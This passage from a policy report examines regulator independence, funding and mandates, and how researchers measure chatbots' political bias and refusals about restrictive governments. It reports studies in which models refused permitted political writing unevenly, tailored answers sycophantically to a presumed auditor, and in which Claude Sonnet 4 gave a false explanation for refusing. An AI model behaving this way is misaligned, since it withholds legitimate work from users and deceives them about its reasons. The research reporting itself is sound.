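They then found that legal protection had a positive but modest effect on independence in practice, holding constant the rule of law and the number of veto players. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection, a typical difference between agencies, raised independence in practice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect. By their calculation, Greece's financial regulator could be as independent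 in practice as Germany's only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample.

The finding is fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between law and practice was practically zero (0.03). When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months instead of six, the effect of legal protection narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. They found no sign that politicians interfered more in the fields they care about most, but their sample included no media regulators, so this is only mildly reassuring.

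Hanretty and Koop's measure would also have given the wrong result for Hungary. The Media Council's chair did not change within six months of the elections of 2014, 2018 or 2022, so the council would have appeared safe from political interference. It would have appeared vulnerable in 2026, when a new government removed a chair whom Fidesz had chosen. Hanretty and Koop knew that an obedient regulator may also stay in the job for a long time. They checked the 26 chief executives who had served 12 years or more and found little sign of obedience. Most of their countries had changed governments during that time, so these chiefs had usually worked under rival parties. In Hungary, neither Koltay nor his predecessor worked under rival parties before 2026.

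*Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) compared 36 broadcasters around the world. Those with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, once the size of each country's news market was taken into account. The polarisation of the party system made no significant difference. Hanretty's longer study, *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (2009), uses the histories of six European broadcasters, including the BBC and Italy's RAI, to suggest why the market matters. Broadcasters in large news markets borrowed working habits from press agencies and learned from journalists' associations. Those in small markets had fewer such habits to borrow, and politicians intervened more. AI regulators have no comparable profession to draw on yet, although auditors and statisticians could supply some of the same habits.

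The most recent scores come from CMPF's *Media Pluralism Monitor*, whose 2026 edition appeared in June. Country experts assess about 200 variables, which CMPF combines into 20 risk indicators scored from 0 to 100%. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reported an overall risk of 75% for Hungary and 30% for Germany, with an EU average of 49%. *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon et al., 2025) lists the independence and effectiveness of the media authority as one of five indicators in the fundamental protection area. Hungary scored 69% in that area. These figures fit the case histories, but they don't rate the regulator alone because they also reflect surveillance of journalists and access to public records.

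CMPF's Hungarian report mainly describes the last full year under Orbán. It says the council's members included former municipal councillors, political advisers and Fidesz communications directors. Later editions may show whether risk fell under the new council, although the government is changing public television in the same period.

Another limit of expert assessments is that the experts may be part of the dispute. Gábor Polyák, who provided the Hungarian answers for Lacourt's 2025 report on regulators, was then a leading critic of the Media Council and is now its chair. Lacourt reduced this risk by asking the regulators to check the facts.

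### What the studies cannot show about cause

These studies show that legal protection and independence sometimes go together, but they cannot show that legal protection produces independence. A government that already intends to leave a regulator alone loses little by writing independence into law. A distrusted government may pass an impressive law to reassure investors or the EU and then ignore it.

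Gilardi found weaker statutes in countries with many veto players, while Hanretty and Koop found more independence in practice there. Coalition partners who block each other leave a regulator alone, whatever its legal protections. This pattern alone would pull the raw correlation between legal and actual independence towards zero, even if every good statute worked. Hanretty and Koop could adjust for veto players because they had counted them, but they could not adjust for unmeasured influences, such as a prime minister's temperament.

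Following one regulator before and after a change in its rules would give better evidence. *Slaughter* removed the FTC's protection from dismissal on a single day, while the president and most of the statute stayed the same. But commissioners had reason to fear dismissal well before the ruling, because Trump had dismissed the two Democrats 15 months earlier. In Hungary, a new government arrived together with the new rules, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers could learn more from small reforms that were not prompted by a change of government, although those attract less attention.

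### Who pays, and who sets the amount

A regulator's funding depends on who pays and who decides how much it may spend. American companies pay the FCC's fees, but Congress sets the total every year, so the fees do not free the commission from politicians. Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, and its spending has to stay within a limit agreed with the government. Hungary's regulator also had its own income, but this did not make it independent, because one party chose the people who spent the money.

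Ministers who set a regulator's budget can weaken it without dismissing anyone. A budget cut requires no accusation, looks like an ordinary saving, and leaves the regulator with no individual decision to challenge in court. Formal checks on whether a regulator has enough staff are rare, according to Lacourt's 2026 summary. A regulator that complains of being underfunded therefore has little evidence to support its claim.

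Gilardi's index gives its top score for funding source to an agency funded entirely by fees from the industry it regulates. In Hanretty and Koop's version, the source of funds has a weight of 0.13, compared with 1.16 for whether the head has a fixed term. The low weight means that funding rules are a poor predictor of the other provisions in the statute. It does not measure how much a budget cut changes a regulator's behaviour.

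The way the law calculates fees determines how closely they tie a regulator to industry. Suppose an AI regulator funded entirely by industry fees costs €20 million a year, and one developer earns 40% of the industry's revenue in the country. If the fee is a fixed percentage of revenue, that developer pays €8 million, and the regulator loses two fifths of its income if the developer leaves. This would give its staff a reason to treat the developer leniently. If the law instead sets the budget first and divides the bill among the companies, the regulator still gets its €20 million when the developer leaves. But the other companies' combined bill rises from €12 million to €20 million, which gives them good reason to lobby for a smaller regulator.

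Hanretty and Koop indirectly tested whether closeness to industry strengthens an agency against politicians. They asked whether agencies were more independent in economies where business and government cooperate closely, and found that overall they were not. The result is weak evidence about fees in particular, but it does not support the idea that relying on companies makes a regulator more independent of ministers.

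AI has no equivalent of the household fee that pays for most of the German media authorities' work. A parliament could approximate it by fixing an AI regulator's budget for six or seven years, longer than a parliamentary term, and having the treasury collect the levy from companies. The regulator would then receive the same amount even if a developer left the market or a minister objected to a ruling. Parliament could still repeal the arrangement, but only by a public vote.

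## Mandates, evidence and outside checks compared

A regulator with secure members and a guaranteed budget still has to follow its mandate. If the law requires it to decide which chatbots are biased, even honest members have to take positions in political arguments, and members loyal to a party can use the same law against the party's critics. The table sorts some of the powers in the earlier cases by what the regulator has to judge.

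| Power | What someone must decide | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50 labels | Did AI make this, and does it carry the required mark? | Mostly conduct | In force since August 2026 |
| India: labels on synthetic media | Does this look real, and does it carry a label? | Mostly conduct | In force since February 2026 |
| Germany: broadcasting licences | Does the station have a licence? | Conduct | Authorities banned RT DE within seven weeks |
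| Hungary: radio licence renewal | Has the station repeatedly broken the rules? | Conduct | Klubrádió lost its frequency |
| South Korea: fines for false information | Has a court found this false, and did the person keep spreading it? | Conduct, once a court has judged the truth | In force since July 2026 |
| Poland: KRRiT's fine on TVN | Did news reports encourage illegal acts? | Viewpoint | KRRiT withdrew the fine |
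| UK: due impartiality | Did the programme adequately reflect other views? | Viewpoint | Ofcom ruled against governing-party MPs |
| US: the FCC's public interest standard | Did a station distort the news? | Viewpoint | The chair threatened stations over a comedian's remarks |
| US: the FTC's chatbot proposal | Did a developer steer answers towards an ideology? | Viewpoint | No final version yet |
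| India: fact-check unit | Is a claim about the government false or misleading? | Viewpoint | A court struck the rule down |

### Do narrow mandates resist partisan use?

Under a conduct rule, people know in advance how to comply. A hostile regulator has no grounds to punish a campaign that labels its deepfakes, whereas TVN could not have known which report on a protest KRRiT would treat as encouragement to break the law. Outsiders can also check a regulator's work more easily under a conduct rule, because anyone can see whether a video carried a label, while fair-minded people can disagree about whether a programme was balanced.

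Klubrádió is the main evidence against this view. Hungary's Media Council took away its frequency under a conduct rule, partly for late paperwork. The American inquiry into Disney's hiring was also formally about conduct, although a judge found that the FCC had probably ordered ABC's early renewals because of the network's speech. Both regulators could cite a real rule against a broadcaster that the government disliked.

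Labelling rules allow the same thing. Suppose two parties each publish 50 unlabelled deepfakes, and the authority fines one party for 20 of them and the other for two. All 22 fines are correct, and a court that looked at them one at a time would uphold every one. The bias appears only when someone compares the fines with the 78 videos the authority ignored, and a public register of complaints would make that comparison possible.

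Selective enforcement of a conduct rule is still less dangerous than a biased reading of a viewpoint rule, because the target can avoid punishment by complying. The danger also depends on the penalty. Klubrádió's breaches would have mattered little if the law had punished late reports with a small fine. Lawmakers who want a narrow mandate to protect critics therefore also have to reserve the loss of a licence or a ban on a service for serious breaches.

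Rules against falsehood require somebody to decide what is true, even though they can look like conduct rules because lying is something a person does. India gave that job to a government unit, while South Korea's regulator can fine someone only after a court has ruled. A deepfake rule avoids most of this problem because whether a camera or a computer made a video is a question of fact. Detection tools still make mistakes, however, and exceptions for satire require judgment.

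Supporters of viewpoint mandates can point to Ofcom, which has enforced one for more than 20 years and has ruled against the governing party's own MPs. Without a duty of impartiality, a rich owner could run a national channel for one party. Ofcom's record shows that such a mandate does not make a regulator partisan, but it does raise the stakes of each appointment, because the next chair's opinion of what counts as balance will matter more. Balance is also harder to judge in AI. Ofcom can watch a programme, but a regulator has to test a chatbot on many questions, and the result depends heavily on how it tests.

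### How researchers measure a chatbot's politics

The oldest way to test a model for political bias is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of these to six leading models and collected 30,990 responses. All six leaned left. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell from 70–77% to 14–43% on the 500 survey questions that most divided the American parties. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far. Asked who was probably behind an unsigned question, the models usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic, and they mostly expected that person to want the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel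 do not dismiss the left lean as an error, but a single score cannot show how a model will treat conservative users.

Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use. The tester sends the model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as requests for essays defending the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies, and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, in which one of Anthropic's own models graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader agreed with GPT-5 as grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. The two AI graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix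 to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that did not do what the user had asked.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran Anthropic's test on newer models and added two measures, based on 50 pairs of topics such as Obama and Reagan. One measure scores how fully each answer does what the user asked, and the other compares the tone and framing of the two answers. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, offering a critique of particular laws and movements instead.

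| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Helpfulness | Similar tone and framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 79% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 72% | 25% |

If a regulator set a pass mark of 80%, three of these models would pass the first test and none would pass the others. Phan and colleagues also showed that developers can improve the scores through training. When they trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts, its average on their two measures rose from 36% to 78%, higher than that of any leading model they tested.

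OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades single answers to about 500 questions. The questions cover 100 topics, each asked about in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model checks each answer for five faults, including opinions stated as the chatbot's own, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models, and strongly worded liberal prompts pulled the models furthest from neutral. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles a question on immigration.

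Refusal rates are the simplest measure. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models the same political questions with different user biographies attached. Llama 4 Scout declined 13.5% of questions when the biography suggested a conservative and 3.1% for the contrasting profile. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. Refusals are a narrow measure, though, because a model that never refuses can still give one side weaker arguments.

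With user ratings, members of the public grade the answers instead of an AI. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible, in equal measure, from both sides of an issue. They asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then to rate answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's normal answers scored 0.72 with the more liberal side and 0.60 with the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with the liberal side. Grok scored about 0.6 with both, so it was balanced but less popular. GPT did best when told to write one paragraph for each side, scoring 0.69 with the liberal side and 0.68 with the conservative side.

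Andrew Hall and two coauthors also found that users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change in the instructions made many of them seem more neutral, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

If approval from both sides is the test, no official has to define the political centre. But approval does not measure truth, and both sides may like a comforting error. For this reason, Stray and colleagues asked about disputes over values, such as carbon taxes, and not about whether the climate is changing. Their method therefore cannot settle questions of factual accuracy, which the FTC's proposal is about. Some people also reject balance itself. One participant disliked a two-sided answer on school vouchers because they thought the other side was wrong.

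### A gap of six points

Suppose a regulator sends a chatbot 400 prompts about each of two parties. The chatbot refuses 48 prompts about party A (12%) and 72 about party B (18%), a gap of six percentage points. The standard error, which shows how far chance alone would typically move the gap, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 11 points. Chance is unlikely to explain it, so party B would have material for a headline and the regulator might open a case.

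Suppose the chatbot treats the parties identically, refusing half of all requests for insulting jokes about a named politician and a tenth of everything else. The set for party A contains 20 such jokes, which gives 10 refusals plus 38 from the other 380 prompts, or 48. The set for party B contains 80 jokes, which gives 40 refusals plus 32 from the other 320, or 72. These totals match the results above. If each set contained the same number of jokes, the expected gap would be zero. The standard error does not account for the different mix of prompts, because it measures only the effect of chance.

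Wording can have an equally large effect in real tests. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, asked GPT 5.4 mini for information on climate change using two sets of prompts meant to be neutral. On a scale from –2 to 2, where negative scores favour urgent climate action, the model scored –1.63 on prompts that slotted a topic into a fixed template and –0.39 on prompts that another AI model had written to resemble real users' questions. The model seems to have read the template's phrase about climate change and "the appropriate policy response" as a claim that the problem was severe.

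A partisan regulator could get the finding it wanted by choosing the prompts, without falsifying any answers. The best protection is to take that choice away from it. Each party could write half the prompts, every prompt could be paired with a version that swaps the parties, and the regulator could publish its method before seeing any results. Even then, the test could show only that a model treats the parties differently, not that anyone intended it to.

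### Models that decline to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, looked for signs of government influence in the answers of ten AI models from six companies. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, covers five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers asked the models in English, from Australia, to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in each place. Other prompts asked for opinions or for material that referred to violence. They repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

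The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
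| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. It sometimes gave the false explanation that it did not target any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy to a user in Australia, where that law does not apply.

The Oversight Board says it cannot tell why the models behaved this way. Government pressure could explain the pattern, but so could developers training their models to avoid putting users in danger, because protest is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. The answers to the opinion questions support the second explanation. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their stated reasons mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. The models were also more likely to recommend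 supporting the permissive governments.

Taiwan doesn't fit the division, because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Wariness about anything to do with China may matter as well as local law. The averages for these ten places are precise because they are based on thousands of responses, but ten hand-picked places support only a cautious claim about the rest of the world. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than the public chatbots, which may have extra instructions.

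Governments can influence a model without contacting its developer, by shaping the data it is trained on. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study of such data by American academics, published in Nature in May. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it was not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depended on the definition. The academics found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expected governments to try.

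### Pressure outside the regulator's reach

The Oversight Board then sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* by board member Asare-Kyei (2026). The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or chatbots' answers from AI companies, or had asked companies to make models include or leave out particular information or opinions.

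None of the agencies supplied the information. Twelve, including Ofcom and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, said they did not have it or had no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, and did not reply when the board narrowed it. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding anything. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and South Africa's communications department sent no formal response.

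These replies don't prove that officials are secretly pressing companies, because an agency that has never contacted an AI company would also have nothing to hand over. But the replies can also leave out contact that did happen. India's IT ministry was among the agencies that reported having no information or policy, although in March 2024 it had publicly told companies not to let their AI systems permit bias. It may not regard a general advisory as a request. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, as Asare-Kyei notes, but those counts would not include a minister's complaint about a chatbot's answer.

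An independent regulator can do little when a minister telephones an AI company to complain about its model, because the regulator's powers apply only to companies. The company may want a government contract, a permit for a data centre or a gentler investigation by another agency, and it may think of these even if the minister doesn't mention them. If the company then changes its model, it can describe the change as an improvement in accuracy, and the regulator may not know that anyone asked for it.

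The known cases of pressure were public. Brendan Carr threatened broadcasters in an interview, Rajeev Chandrasekhar accused Google on X, and Thierry Breton published his letter to Elon Musk. Private pressure would not appear on this list, so nobody can say how common it is.

### What each safeguard costs

Publishing its tests and reasons makes it harder for a regulator to hide favouritism. Ofcom's rulings on GB News set out the programmes and the rules it applied, so the channel could challenge its reasoning in court and critics on the other side could count the programmes. Outsiders can repeat the tests in its Grok audit. However, writing full reasons slows every decision, and a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass. Chalkidis found that AI models recognised template prompts as artificial far more readily than people did. A regulator could make it harder to train for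 the test by publishing the method first and the exact prompts after the decision.

Logs of contact between ministers and AI companies would help most against informal pressure. They would create a dated record like the one that helped ABC win its injunction, even when officials are more careful than Trump and Carr. Combined with weekly tests that ask a chatbot the same questions, a log could show that its answers about a scandal changed four days after a minister's call. This would not prove that the call caused the change, but a judge or journalist would know what to ask.

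A log may lead officials to use private messages instead, and it could also discourage useful calls, such as a warning about a forged video on the eve of a vote. Publishing the log after three months, with a longer delay for criminal investigations, would partly address this objection. Companies should also keep their own logs, so that an entry missing from one log would appear in the other. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose government requests that affect their models and tell users when such a request, or informal pressure, has shaped an answer. This is practical, since Meta already tells users when it removes a post at a government's request.

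Suspending an order until a court has heard the appeal reduces what a government gains from a bad order. Platforms in India have three hours to obey a removal notice, so an author who wins a year later gains very little. Under automatic suspension, the post would stay up in the meantime. This safeguard slows enforcement the most, because a fake nude image or a fraudulent advertisement would also stay up, and a rich company could appeal every order to gain time. Lawmakers could limit suspension to orders about political content and give the court a few days to rule. Suspension also protects people only as far as the courts do. Before Klubrádió's licence expired, a Budapest court upheld the refusal to renew it, so suspension would have kept the station on FM only until its Hungarian appeals ran out. The EU's court ruled against Hungary years later.

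Court review has the strongest record of any safeguard here. Judges stopped India's fact-check unit and the FCC's review of ABC, and Germany's constitutional court took away the politicians' veto at ZDF. But courts hear only the cases that someone can afford to bring, and they usually rule after the damage has begun. They can also disagree for years, as they did over South Korea's two-member commission. Court review weakens democratic control too, because voters can't remove a judge who reads a law too narrowly, although parliament can rewrite the law.

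Parliamentary scrutiny is useful mainly for making people answer questions in public. Ian Cheshire told British MPs that an adviser to the prime minister had sounded him out before he applied to chair Ofcom, and at a later hearing he made his remark about a left-wing GB News. Neither statement would have appeared in an annual report. But the government usually has a majority on the committee and can be gentle with its own appointees, so an opposition MP should chair it.

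Parliamentary scrutiny threatens a regulator's independence when the same parliament can also punish. Poland's parliament used a rejected annual report to end the terms of a whole broadcasting council in 2010, and South Korea's National Assembly suspended a regulator's chair for 174 days by impeaching her. A committee can provide most of the benefit of scrutiny if it can summon a regulator, demand its files and publish a critical report, but cannot dismiss or suspend anyone. The drawback is that an official who performs badly without breaking any rule stays until the term ends.
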